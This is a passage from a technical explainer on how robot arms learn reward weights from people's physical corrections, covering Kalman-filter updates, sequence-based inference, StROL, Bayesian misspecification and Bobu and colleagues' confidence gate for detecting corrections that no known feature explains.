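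Suppose, again with invented numbers, that h is 0.5 and N is 0.05 for both features, and treat the two weights separately. The robot is unsure about height, with a variance of 1, so K is about 1.67 and the push raises the height weight by 0.25. It is already sure about the laptop, with a variance of 0.01, so K is only about 0.10 and the laptop weight falls by 0.002, instead of 0.04 under the basic rule. If the laptop variance were also 1, the laptop weight would fall by 0.033, so the variance greatly reduces the change only when the robot is already sure about a weight.

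Later pushes also change the weights less than earlier ones, unlike under the basic rule. The first push reduces the variance of the height weight from 1 to about 0.17, and a second push of the same size raises the weight by only 0.14.

With several weights, h becomes a matrix whose columns are the same Jᵢ that the one-weight rule replaces with ones and zeros. The matrix can help even when the robot is unsure about the laptop. If lowering the cup by 0.15 always raises laptop proximity by 0.02, the robot can calculate that increase in advance. It then attributes nearly the whole push to height and barely changes the laptop weight. This works because the filter assumes that the person aims for her ideal path each time and misses it by random errors.

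Losey and O'Malley also use the uncertainty to let the robot choose, while it is still learning, the situations in which people correct it. The variance after a correction depends on where the arm and the objects are but not on what the person does, so the robot can calculate beforehand how much it would learn. If the laptop is far from the robot's path, small corrections leave laptop proximity unchanged and teach the robot nothing about how much weight to give it. The robot learns more if it starts closer to the laptop, or in a virtual scene where the laptop is nearer.

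Once people stop correcting the robot, it can plan cautiously. It considers its best estimate of the weights and alternatives one standard deviation away, finds the best path for each, and plans for the alternative whose best path is worst. In the paper's example, someone pushes the arm away from a laptop with a table nearby, and the robot learns to avoid both. A robot that tracks its uncertainty is sure about the laptop but unsure about the table, so it avoids the table as a precaution. But as the paper points out, the person may want the arm to cross the table. Planning cautiously limits the harm from a wrong guess, but it doesn't help the robot work out what the person meant.

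All the evidence for this method comes from simulation. The simulated person moved only the worst point on the robot's path towards where she wanted it, which breaks the Kalman filter's assumption about random errors. Across 48 scenes with different starting positions, laptops and tables, the filter still reached lower error and regret than the coactive rule with a matched step size. Choosing the scenes helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and was unsure about the other. The experiments did not test whether real people's slips are regular enough for the filter to handle.

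### Interpreting several pushes together

A person may also deliberately make a change that she intends to fix with her next push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* uses the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. The person can only move one arm at a time, so pushing the first arm towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag. The bag recovers its shape when she moves the second arm to match. A robot that interprets the first push without considering the second concludes that the bag's shape does not matter.

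The method scores the whole sequence instead. In cost form, the score of n pushes under a candidate objective θ is

D(θ) = −Σ δⁿ⁻ᵗ C(ξₜ; θ) − γ Σ ‖uₜ‖²

where uₜ is push number t, ξₜ is the path after that push, δ reduces the importance of earlier paths and γ sets the penalty for effort. The robot then compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the best score that any sequence of n pushes could have achieved under the same objective. The probability of the sequence is approximately exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)).

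For someone who cares about the bag, the first push in the example lowers the score. But she could not have moved both arms at once, so even the best possible sequence includes some squeezing or stretching. Her sequence therefore scores only slightly below the best one, and the robot does not conclude that she is indifferent to the bag.

To find D*(θ), the robot must search over both when and how to push. It runs this search before the task for a set of candidate objectives and stores the results, so it can update its beliefs after each push during the task.

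In the test with real arms, nine people each corrected the robots in five episodes, and the robots had to identify the right objective among three candidates. They succeeded 82% of the time with the sequence method and 31% when they treated each push separately. Guessing would give about 33%. They succeeded 53% of the time when they compared only the original path with the final one, which they could do only after all the corrections. When they treated each push separately, the probability of the right objective sometimes started high and fell as more pushes came in.

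The task was hard for a robot that interprets pushes separately, because no single push could improve the goal without disturbing the bag. In a browser simulation with 15 other participants, comparing only the original and final paths worked about as well as the sequence method when participants corrected one robot, but much worse when they corrected two. Someone correcting a single arm holding a coffee cup can often fix the whole problem in one movement, so interpreting pushes together may help less in that case.

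### Training the rule on imperfect teachers

Mehta and colleagues prepare the robot for people's mistakes in advance by training StROL's neural network on simulated people drawn from a prior. During the task, the network takes the robot's state, its current reward weights and the person's push as input, and adds a correction to the basic update.

In the worked example, the basic update moves the weights in the direction (0.15, −0.02). Suppose that, under the prior, people who want a low cup nearly always have a laptop weight of about 1.0. The network could then learn to add roughly (0, 0.02), which cancels the side effect and leaves the rest of the update unchanged.

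Mehta and colleagues keep the network's correction no larger than the basic update, so at most it can cancel or double that update. Without a limit, the network could keep pulling the weights towards preferences that were common in training, and a person with unusual wishes might be unable to teach them to the robot. If the limit were too tight, the network would have little effect. Designers have to choose the balance, and the researchers advise keeping the correction small when designers lack a reliable prior or model of how people err.

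StROL depends heavily on its prior. In one simulation, 100 artificial people taught a robot arm to approach a plate and avoid a cup, or the reverse. When people behaved as expected, StROL had lower regret than the basic rule and the one-weight rule, and it kept that advantage as their pushes became noisier. With a wrong prior, it did no better than either rule. A wrong prior may be worse than none, since StROL can still have an advantage without one.

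In the user study, twelve participants taught a seven-joint arm to carry a cup near a plate and a pitcher. Each person did three tasks with StROL, with the one-weight rule, and with a method from Bobu and colleagues that ignores pushes unrelated to the robot's features. With StROL, participants spent less time correcting the arm and the learned path had lower regret (p < 0.05 for both). They also found the arm more intuitive to teach. With the other two methods, some people corrected the arm for a long time without much improvement, and others gave up after a few pushes.

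However, StROL had an advantage because its prior included the objectives of two of the three tasks, while the other methods had no comparable information. The study therefore measures the combined benefit of a good prior and the new rule. The third task's objective was outside the prior, but the reported significance tests combine all three tasks. The study also did not include the basic rule that updates every weight.

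People may err differently with different robots. For the user study, the researchers trained StROL on random errors of 25% of the push's size, with no consistent bias. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* investigates whether people correct a robot differently depending on how competent it is and how easy its motion is to read. If they do, an error model that fits corrections to the robot's first clumsy attempts may stop fitting as the robot improves.

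### When the push concerned none of the known features

All four methods rely on the robot having a feature for whatever the person wanted to change. Losey and colleagues state this assumption, and Losey and O'Malley assume that the person and the robot both know the features. In the grocery experiment, the researchers chose the true objective from the robot's list of three. In StROL, the simulated teachers all want some weighting of the features the robot already has.

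When this assumption is wrong, as with the woman who pushes the arm away from her body, the one-weight rule still updates the weight of the known feature that changed most, even if it changed only slightly.

With the Kalman filter, the robot also becomes more certain. The new variance does not depend on what the push was, so a push that fits none of the features reduces the variance as much as one the robot predicted exactly.

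The sequence method comes closer to detecting corrections that no candidate reward explains, because D(θ) would be far below D*(θ) for every candidate. But the robot uses these differences only to compare the candidates with one another. StROL's network was trained only on teachers whose wishes the robot could represent, so it had no examples in which the right response was to leave every weight unchanged.

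In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person repeatedly turned a cup upright, but the robot had no feature for the cup's angle. It changed the weight on distance to the table instead, and the arm began to oscillate.

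## How can a robot notice that no candidate reward explains a correction?

That robot changed the wrong weight because it could only compare the weightings it had. A robot that keeps a full probability distribution over rewards, known as a posterior, has the same problem. It can become almost certain of a reward that explains the pushes worse than chance.

### How a bad explanation wins

Suppose a robot arm considers only two rewards and starts by giving each a probability of 50%. Reward A favours carrying the cup low, and reward B favours keeping it away from the laptop. The woman pushes the arm away from her body, and the cup drops a little. Neither reward measures the arm's distance from her body. The likelihood of her push is how probable it would be under a given explanation. In this invented example, it is 0.010 if she wanted A, 0.002 if she wanted B, and 0.020 if she pushed at random.

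To update, the robot multiplies each reward's probability by the likelihood that reward gives the push, then rescales the results to add up to one. A makes the push five times as likely as B does, so A's probability rises to 83% after one push, 96% after a second push like it and 99% after a third. Yet A makes each push only half as likely as random pushing would, and the robot never uses the random-pushing likelihood of 0.020. Only the ratio of A's likelihood to B's affects the update, so A would still reach 99% if both likelihoods were a hundred times smaller.

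More pushes make this worse. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the probability of a hypothesis θ after n observations is roughly proportional to

p(θ) exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

where p(θ) is its prior probability. The term d(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much less probable the hypothesis makes the data than the true process does, as an average difference in log-probability per observation. The smallest divergence among all the hypotheses is d*. In the example, d(B) is larger than d(A) by log 5, so after three pushes B is 125 times less probable than A. A large d* would mean that even the best hypothesis fits badly, but the formula subtracts d* from every candidate's divergence, so the final probabilities carry no trace of it.

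*The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this result for a finite list of hypotheses, like A and B. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a version for much richer models, so adding rewards to the list isn't enough by itself. If the true reward is still missing, the probability gathers around the closest candidate.

The closest candidate may also be a poor guide to action. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* points out that it may not give accurate values for the quantities people care about. Reward A predicts the woman's pushes better than B, but a robot that acts on A will lower the cup for no reason. The robot can also be confident in one candidate when neither is better. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a case where two models are equally bad, but there is a real chance that the posterior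 will strongly favour one of them.

### Adding random pushing to the list

One remedy is to add random pushing as a third hypothesis. If all three hypotheses start equally probable, the same three pushes raise the probability of random pushing to 89% and lower A to 11% and B to below 0.1%. The robot still doesn't know what the woman wants, but it now has good reason not to act on A.

It is hard to decide how likely a push should be under the new hypothesis, because that depends on the range of pushes the robot considers possible. If the range were four times as wide, each push would have a likelihood of 0.005 under random pushing instead of 0.020. The same three pushes would then leave A at 88% and random pushing at 11%. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* warns against treating a "none of the above" hypothesis as a minor technical fix, partly because adding it can substantially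 change the other probabilities, even if someone can calculate the likelihood of the data under it.

The paper recommends checking the model against the data instead. A robot that was 99% sure of A could simulate many pushes by someone who wants A and count how many looked as odd as the woman's. If almost none did, the robot should distrust A, even if it had no alternative. Passing the check would be weak evidence for the model unless the check was likely to catch a wrong one.

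Bobu and colleagues' method for robot arms combines elements of both approaches. It explicitly allows for the possibility of random pushing, and its real-time version also checks each push for wasted effort.

### From rationality to confidence

An earlier proposal for detecting missing features used orders instead of pushes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a person's weights from her orders and then does what those weights favour. Some orders are not the best choice under any weights. In their example, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the first or third action scores at least as well as the second, so the robot has no reason to prefer the second even when the person orders it.

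Milli and colleagues proved that a robot using the weights that best fit a person's first order will follow that order whenever some allowed weights make it the best choice. A robot that is about to disobey a first order therefore has evidence that it is missing a feature. Pushes need a graded test rather than a yes-or-no one, because hardly anyone pushes an arm in exactly the best way, even when the robot has every feature the person cares about.

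The noisily rational model already includes a number, β, that can help a robot notice when no candidate reward explains a correction. β usually describes how rational the person is, but *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed using it to measure how well the robot's model predicts the person. The paper studied a small quadcopter that had to fly through a room without hitting someone walking there. It predicted her path by assuming that she would take the most direct route to a known destination. If she walked around a coffee spill, she appeared irrational only because the quadcopter's model didn't include the spill.

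The quadcopter in Fisac and colleagues' system updates a probability distribution over about ten values of β each time it observes the person's movement. When β is low, its predictions spread over more of the room, so it leaves her more space. It gives old evidence less weight over time, because the same model can fit a person well at one moment and badly at the next. In simulations with recorded walks around the spill, the quadcopter kept a safer distance and arrived sooner than it did with a fixed high or low β.

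For a robot arm, the uncertain model concerns what the robot itself should optimize. Bobu and colleagues have the robot keep a joint belief b(θ, β), which gives a probability to every combination of weights and confidence. After a push u, the new belief is

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) b(θ, β)

β is called situational confidence. At β = 0, every push is equally probable whatever θ is, so the joint belief over β and θ already includes the possibility that the person is pushing at random.

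The earlier example shows the effect. Suppose β is either 0 or 1 and all four combinations of reward and β are equally probable at first. The table compares the woman's three pushes, for which A's likelihood is 0.010, with three pushes that A explains well, for which it is 0.100. The other likelihoods are the same in both cases.

| | Probability of A without β | Probability of A with β | Probability that β = 0 |
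|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly explained pushes | 99% | 53% | 94% |
| Well-explained pushes | Over 99.9% | 99% | 2% |

Without β, the robot is almost certain of A in both cases. With β, the poorly explained pushes barely change its belief in A, because it attributes them mostly to something outside its list. Bobu and colleagues note that if all the probability were on β = 0, the robot's belief about the weights would not change at all.

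The objection about the range of possible pushes still applies, since β = 0 spreads the probability evenly over whatever range the robot considers. When the method learns from full demonstrations, it compares each one with 1,500 sampled paths. Bobu and colleagues generated these paths by planning for random weights, and they say this choice works well in practice but has no theoretical justification.

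### Raising the flag

To decide whether it can explain an input, the robot finds the most probable β for each set of weights θ. If that value is below a threshold ε for every θ, the robot flags the input as unexplained. One θ with a higher β is enough for the robot to treat the input as explained.

For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues used 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. A computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup low gave the correct weights and the highest β. A person's less exact demonstration of the same behaviour also gave the correct weights, but with a moderately high β. When they generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from someone's body, which the robot could not represent, the probability spread across all the weights at the lowest values of β. They suggest using a few simulated paths like these to choose ε.

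Comparing β with ε only makes sense if all the weight vectors have the same length. In the noisily rational model, β multiplies the cost, so a larger β has the same effect as larger weights. For example, weights of (0.6, 0.8) with β = 5 predict the same behaviour as weights of (3, 4) with β = 1. If the robot allowed both, it could describe the same person with a β above or below any threshold. This gives Bobu and colleagues a second reason to keep every weight vector at length one. The vector's direction then represents what the person wants, and β measures how well that explains her behaviour.

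This also means that when a robot's weights are unrestricted, the length of its weight vector is already a kind of confidence estimate, because weights near zero make all paths about equally probable. But that length can't serve as a warning under the basic update rule, which lets the weights keep growing.

### Measuring wasted effort

A robot has time to test every combination of θ and β after a demonstration, but not while someone is pushing its arm. Bobu and colleagues needed a faster way to estimate β, preferably one that did not depend on θ. They found one by assuming that a person decides in two steps. First she chooses the feature totals she wants the path to have. Then she chooses a push that produces them, and the robot estimates β from this second choice alone.

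Consider all the pushes that would produce the same feature totals, Φ(x_D). Their paths all have the same cost, θ·Φ(x_D), so this term cancels when the robot compares them. The only remaining difference is effort:

P(u | Φ(x_D), β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖v‖²) dv

The integral covers every push v that produces those totals. To make it easier to compute, Bobu and colleagues extend it to all pushes, with a heavy penalty on those that produce different totals. They then apply Laplace's method, as in the derivation of the basic update rule. This time they centre the approximation on u*, the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the known features:

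u* = the push v with the smallest ‖v‖² such that Φ(x_R + μA⁻¹v) = Φ(x_D)

Leaving out constants that do not involve β, the result is

P(u | Φ(x_D), β) ∝ β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of a push, one for each joint torque. The two factors pull in opposite directions. The exponential favours a small β when the person has wasted a lot of effort. The factor β^(k/2) favours a large β, because a more precise person concentrates her pushes in a smaller region, which makes each push in that region more probable.

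To find the β that fits best, the robot takes the logarithm and sets its derivative with respect to β to zero:

k/(2β) − λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) = 0

which gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The estimate β̂ is high when the person used little more effort than necessary, and low when a much lighter push would have changed the known features just as much.

As an invented example, let k = 3, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 4, and suppose the robot has a feature for the cup's height. In one case, the woman presses almost straight down, and the smallest push that would lower the cup as far has ‖u*‖² = 3.8. She wastes only 0.2, so β̂ = 3/(2 × 0.2) = 7.5. In another case, she pushes the arm away from her body with the same force, and the cup happens to drop a little. A downward push with ‖u*‖² = 0.5, about a third of the force she used, would have lowered it as much. She wastes 3.5, so β̂ is only about 0.43, which means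 her push was very inefficient if she only wanted to lower the cup.

When a push changes none of the known features, u* is zero and all the effort counts as wasted. A perfectly efficient push makes β̂ infinite. Bobu and colleagues note that a prior on β is often appropriate, and such a prior could keep the estimate finite.

The robot finds u* with a standard numerical optimizer, which can fail if it starts from a bad guess. Starting from a push of zero gave reasonable results, even though that push doesn't satisfy the requirement on the features. If the optimizer stops at a push that is larger than necessary, the robot underestimates the waste and is too confident.

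β̂ also depends on how hard the person pushes, because the formula measures the total wasted effort rather than the share of effort wasted. Suppose the features change in proportion to the force. If the woman pushes straight down twice as hard as before, both squared forces become four times as large, and β̂ falls from 7.5 to about 1.9. If she pushes away from her body with a tenth of the original force, β̂ rises from 0.43 to about 43. A very gentle push in the wrong direction therefore looks better explained than a firm push in the right one. The gentle push can do less damage because it also changes the features less, but the robot cannot fairly compare values of β̂ across pushes of very different strength.

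### One estimate for each feature

People often change features they didn't mean to change, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β̂ separately for each feature. When the woman presses the cup down, she also brings it slightly closer to the laptop. Her push is an efficient way to change the cup's height, but probably not its distance from the laptop, because a light push towards the laptop would have brought it just as close. The robot can then rely on the push as evidence about height and give it less weight as evidence about the laptop.

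Separate estimates also reduce the side effects that the one-weight rule tries to prevent, but they depend on how directly the person changed each feature rather than how much it changed. The robot can accept several features or none from one push. The extra computation grows only linearly with the number of features, and the robot can do it in parallel.

### Turning the estimate into a probability

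A β̂ of 0.43 means little by itself because it depends on λ, which the designers choose. Doubling λ halves every β̂, even if the person behaves the same way. Bobu and colleagues therefore convert β̂ into a probability, using pushes whose purpose they already know.

Bobu and colleagues introduce a variable E, which is 1 if the robot's features can explain a push and 0 if they cannot. In their 2018 paper, they call the same variable relevance. The robot never observes E directly, but it can learn which values of β̂ usually occur when E is 1 and which when E is 0.

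To provide examples, 12 people corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. The researchers told each person whether to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The arm followed a fixed path without learning, and each person pushed it only once per run. The researchers then calculated β̂ as if the robot had known different sets of features. The same push could therefore be an example of an explained correction if the set included the feature the person was told to change, and of an unexplained correction if it did not.

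For each feature, they fitted one chi-squared curve, a lopsided bell shape for positive numbers, to the β̂ values of explained pushes and another to those of unexplained pushes. Explained pushes had significantly higher values on average. When the robot feels a new push, it compares the heights of the two curves at the new β̂:

P(E = 1 | β̂) = P(β̂ | E = 1)P(E = 1) / [P(β̂ | E = 1)P(E = 1) + P(β̂ | E = 0)P(E = 0)]

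This calibration removes the arbitrary effect of λ, provided that the robot uses the same λ for the examples and for new pushes.

The result also depends on how common unexplained pushes are. The researchers start with equal probabilities for E = 1 and E = 0. If a certain β̂ is nine times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones, the robot gives E = 1 a probability of 0.1. In a home where nine out of ten pushes concern features the robot knows, the same β̂ should give a probability of 0.5. Designers would need some idea of how complete their feature list is, which is hard to judge because they may not know what they left out. The robot needs the test for the same reason.

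### A gate on the update

The robot then uses this probability to update its weights. For a well-explained push, it keeps the model behind the basic rule, in which the person's weights influence how the features change. For a poorly explained push, it assumes that the known features changed by accident. Bobu and colleagues model these accidental changes as a bell curve centred on zero, with ν setting how narrow it is. The curve does not depend on θ, so an accidental change provides no evidence about the weights.

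Combining the two cases gives an update for a single feature of

θ′ = θ − αG ΔΦ

where ΔΦ = Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R), as before, and G is a gate between 0 and 1:

G = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀)

Here p is P(E = 1 | β̂), L₁ = exp(−θ′ΔΦ) comes from the model of a well-explained push, and L₀ = √(ν/π) exp(−νΔΦ²) is the height of the bell curve for accidental changes. With G = 1, this is the basic rule that Bajcsy and colleagues derived. With G = 0, the weight does not change.

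The gate is the probability that the push was well explained. To compute it, the robot starts with p, which depends on how efficient the push was, and adjusts p according to how much the feature changed. The new weight θ′ appears on both sides of the equation, so the robot must solve for it numerically. The examples here use the current weight in the gate instead of θ′, which simplifies the arithmetic and changes their results only slightly.

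In the earlier worked example, the height total fell by 0.15, the height weight was 0.5 and α was 2, so the basic rule raised the weight by 0.30. With ν = 22, L₁ = exp(0.075), or about 1.08, and L₀ is about 1.61.

If β̂ is high enough to give p = 0.9, the gate is about 0.86. The height weight rises by 0.26, to 0.76, which is most of the full update. If p = 0.1, the gate is about 0.07 and the weight rises by only 0.02. The cup dropped by the same amount in both cases, but the woman pushed it down more directly in the first.

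The gate slows unintended learning but does not stop it, because small updates accumulate. After about fifteen poorly explained pushes like this one, the weight on height would have risen as much as it does after a single push under the basic rule.

### How ν and the units affect the gate

A ν of 22 suits this particular change in height. The next table shows the gate for the same push with other values of ν.

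| ν | Gate when p = 0.9 | Gate when p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 22 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

When ν is very small, the bell curve is so wide that it gives almost no probability to any particular change, and when ν is very large, the curve is so narrow that a change of 0.15 would hardly ever happen by accident. In both cases L₀ is close to zero, and the robot learns from the push even if β̂ indicates that it should not. Bobu and colleagues point out both extremes in their advice on choosing ν. For a change of size ΔΦ, the robot learns least from the push when ν = 1/(2ΔΦ²), which is about 22 for a change of 0.15.

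No single ν is best for every size of change, and a fixed ν can let the robot learn too much from a large change that is poorly explained. Suppose a poorly explained push lowers the height total by 0.45 instead of 0.15, with ν still at 22 and p still at 0.1. This change is very improbable under the bell curve, so the gate opens to about 0.82 and the weight rises by 0.74. A harder push would also have a lower β̂, which should reduce p and partly offset this effect. Even so, the gate gives the least protection against accidental changes that are larger than the designers expected.

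The gate also depends on the units of the features. If the designers record height in units one-tenth as large, the height total falls by 1.5 instead of 0.15. Reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.05 keeps the cost of every path the same, but with ν at 22 and p at 0.1, the gate still rises from 0.07 to almost exactly 1. Dividing ν by 100 to match the new units brings the gate down only to 0.43, because L₀ is a probability density and its value depends on the units. L₁ would change in the same way if the approximation behind the basic rule had not removed Z(θ).

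Changing a feature's units does not affect the estimate β̂. It does not change which pushes have the same effect on the feature, so u* stays the same. Units matter only when the robot turns its confidence into a weight update.

Bobu and colleagues recommend using the labelled pushes again to choose ν. With a suitable value, explained pushes should change the weights appropriately and unexplained pushes should hardly change them. The researchers had no automatic way to choose ν, which they list as a limitation. The calculations above suggest that designers should check ν again whenever they rescale a feature or expect people to push much harder than the people in the examples.

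### What the robot can do about a poorly explained push

The simplest response is for the robot to ignore a flagged correction and continue with the task. Bobu and colleagues suggest this for robots that assist someone at close quarters. The woman's push then cannot teach the robot to lower the cup. But she has to keep holding the arm away from herself, as she would with plain impedance control.

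Milli and colleagues favour a different kind of caution, making the robot more obedient when it detects that it lacks important features. In their model, such a robot can do worse by acting on its own estimate than by following orders. A robot arm could do something similar by following the deformed trajectory for the rest of the task without changing its weights. The woman would get some of the distance she asked for, and the robot would not draw any wider conclusion from her push.

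Reducing the update, as the gate does, makes sense when the robot is unsure whether it understood the correction, because it avoids an all-or-nothing decision based on one noisy estimate. The drawback is that clumsy but well-meant corrections also have less influence, so people may have to push again. A robot that keeps the full joint belief can also plan cautiously. Bobu and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the cost under each θ by β before averaging, so the robot prioritizes the parts of the task it is most confident about.

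If the person and the robot are working together, for instance carrying something, the robot can stop and ask what she meant, but it is less clear what it should ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a robot that tells people which features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations that address them. It finds these features by comparing demonstrations. If people always keep the cup at the same height but hold it at many different angles, the robot has learned what they want for height but not for angle. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses the same problem by using the unclear features to choose which questions to ask.

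Both methods deal with features that the robot already has but that people's input has left unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* explicitly assumes a list of candidate features. In the woman's case, however, the robot's list does not include distance to her body. The robot can report that it did not understand her push, but it cannot ask whether she cares about that distance unless it gets that feature from another source.

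The most ambitious response is to learn the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot updates its weights as usual if β̂ is above the threshold ε, and otherwise switches to learning a new feature from the person. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, which leaves its preferences among paths unchanged at first. It then updates the weights using the push that its earlier features could not explain, so the person does not have to repeat her correction.

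The right threshold depends on which of these responses follows. A low β̂ can also come from an accidental bump or a clumsy attempt to lower the cup. If the robot wrongly ignores a clumsy push, the person can simply push again, but if it wrongly asks her to teach it a feature, she has to stop and explain something it may already know. Designers should therefore set a lower ε for starting a lesson than for ignoring a push, so that the robot needs stronger evidence before it starts a lesson.

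## How reliable is the confidence test?

Bobu and colleagues' 2020 paper reports three experiments on situational confidence, each with twelve people and a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. One used complete demonstrations, one used recorded pushes, and in the third, people pushed the arm to correct it while it was learning. Both experiments with pushes had already appeared in their 2018 paper, so the 2020 paper does not independently confirm those results.

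### Complete demonstrations

Participants practised guiding the arm by hand, then moved the cup from a cupboard shelf to just above the table, passing a laptop on the way. The researchers told them what to prioritize, and afterwards calculated the robot's belief from single paths and from all twelve together. The robot always had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, so the instruction determined whether the robot could represent what the person was trying to do.

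| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | Single demonstrations | All twelve together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 | Right weights, with lower confidence |
| Keep away from your body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights | Even more probability on low confidence |
| Keep away from your body, from another starting position | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop for some paths, low confidence for others | Fairly low confidence, with a lean towards avoiding the laptop |
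| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Right weights, with reasonably high confidence |

The test worked as intended when people demonstrated keeping the robot away from the laptop, or away from their bodies from the original starting position. The two laptop demonstrations that did not give high confidence had passed too close to the laptop. They also affected the pooled result, where β peaked at about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration.

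Pooling uses one β for everybody, so a few poor inputs can lower it a lot. Under the formula for pushes, the best single β for several inputs is the harmonic mean of their separate values. For example, ten inputs with a β of 100 and two with a β of 0.2 have a harmonic mean of about 1.2. A threshold that suits single demonstrations may therefore be too strict for a group of them.

The main text gives no false-alarm or miss rates. If a robot had flagged the two poor laptop demonstrations, its false-alarm rate would have been one in six. With only twelve people, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. For the body-avoiding demonstrations, the researchers show the belief from one example and from the whole group, but don't say how many of the twelve the robot would have flagged individually.

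### Recorded pushes

The researchers calibrated the gate using labelled pushes from twelve other people. On average, β̂ was higher when the robot had the feature the person was told to correct (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Values were close to zero for unexplained pushes and more spread out for explained ones. The researchers attribute the wider spread to differences in how well people made the correction.

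A difference in averages this large would rarely arise by chance, but it does not show that the robot can classify a single push. Converting the F statistic to an effect size shows that whether a candidate reward explained the push accounts for only about 2% of the variance in β̂ not attributed to other factors in the analysis. That figure may understate how well the test works, because a few very high values can inflate the variance and because the robot uses separate curves for each feature. But the 521 degrees of freedom come from only twelve people, and the same push could supply several values, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

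The missing error rates matter because most pushes in a home may concern features the robot already has. Suppose 90 out of 100 pushes concern such features, and the test wrongly flags 20% of those and misses 10% of the rest. The robot then flags 18 pushes about features it has and 9 about features it lacks, so two out of three flags are false alarms.

### Corrections while the robot learns

The live study compared the gated update with the basic rule, which assumes every push is well explained. Twelve participants aged 18 to 30, ten of them with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm in four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other.

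Before each task, participants watched the faulty path and the path they should teach. They then did one practice round and two recorded rounds with each learning method, without knowing how either worked. The study recorded 192 runs in total. None of the participants had used the robot before, so the study also tested whether a gate calibrated on some people works for others.

| | Robot lacked the feature | Robot had the feature |
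|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the gate (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | Less with the gate (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Regret here means the difference in feature totals between the path the arm followed and the ideal path. The learning method had a significant overall effect on regret (F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058). This effect depended on whether the robot had the feature, as shown by a significant interaction (F(1,187) = 6.77, p = 0.0101).

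The result for movement of the weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gate can only shrink a step. It therefore tends to shorten the weights' path even when it shrinks the wrong steps, and a robot that never learned would score best on this measure.

Low regret on poorly explained corrections has a similar problem, since a robot that ignored every push would also avoid unintended learning. The results from the other two tasks make the study persuasive, because such a robot would have kept carrying the cup too high or at the wrong angle. With the gate, the arm still learned those corrections about as well as with the basic rule. But the researchers wanted to show that the gate was no worse, and a non-significant difference cannot fully establish that. They would have needed to set the largest loss that would still count as "no worse" and show that any actual loss was smaller.

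On a seven-point survey, participants also reported noticing less unintended learning with the gate. The paper reports F(1,7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046, but with those degrees of freedom p would be about 0.02, which is still below the usual 0.05 threshold. Participants did not rate the gated robot significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. The gate stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not teach it the missing feature.

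Bobu and colleagues' method did less well in the StROL user study by Mehta and colleagues. StROL's informative prior may explain this. False alarms may also have contributed, since the robot using Bobu and colleagues' method had the features it needed, but the study did not measure how often that robot wrongly ignored a push.

### A known feature that hides the missing one

The test failed when a path that avoided the participant's body also avoided the laptop. With the new starting position, some participants' paths stayed well clear of both, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Others took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, regardless of the laptop, and for them the robot correctly reported low confidence.

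Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot can still do the original task well here by using the laptop feature as a substitute. This works only while the two features stay correlated. If somebody moves the laptop to the other side of the table, a robot that learned to avoid it may carry the coffee closer to the person, and nobody would expect this from its earlier high confidence.

The same thing can happen with pushes. Suppose pushing in one direction changes a feature most efficiently, and let k = 3, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 4, as in the earlier invented examples. The wasted effort is then 4 sin²(a), where a is the angle between the person's push and that direction.

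| Angle from the efficient direction | β̂ |
|---|---|
| 10° | 12.4 |
| 30° | 1.5 |
| 45° | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0.375 |

If the laptop is on the same side of the arm as the person, a push away from her body is also an efficient push away from the laptop. The robot computes a high β̂ and learns from the push as if she had been thinking about the laptop.

Ngui and colleagues found a related ambiguity in 2026, when they tried to teach a robot a new feature. In their simulated scene, a cup stood next to a laptop and only the laptop mattered. They trained four models on paths that led the robot away from the laptop. None learned that the laptop was the cause, and all four assigned a high penalty to the area where both objects had been. When the researchers kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one of the four models learned roughly the right feature. The researchers generated the training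 examples themselves and did not test the method with users, but the result suggests that more flexible models do not separate features that are correlated throughout their training data.

### When people and designers mean different things

People also gave demonstrations that looked poor even though the robot had the right feature. The table feature is summed over the whole path, so the best path drops straight to just above the tabletop and stays there. Most participants instead lowered the cup gradually, which seemed smoother and more natural.

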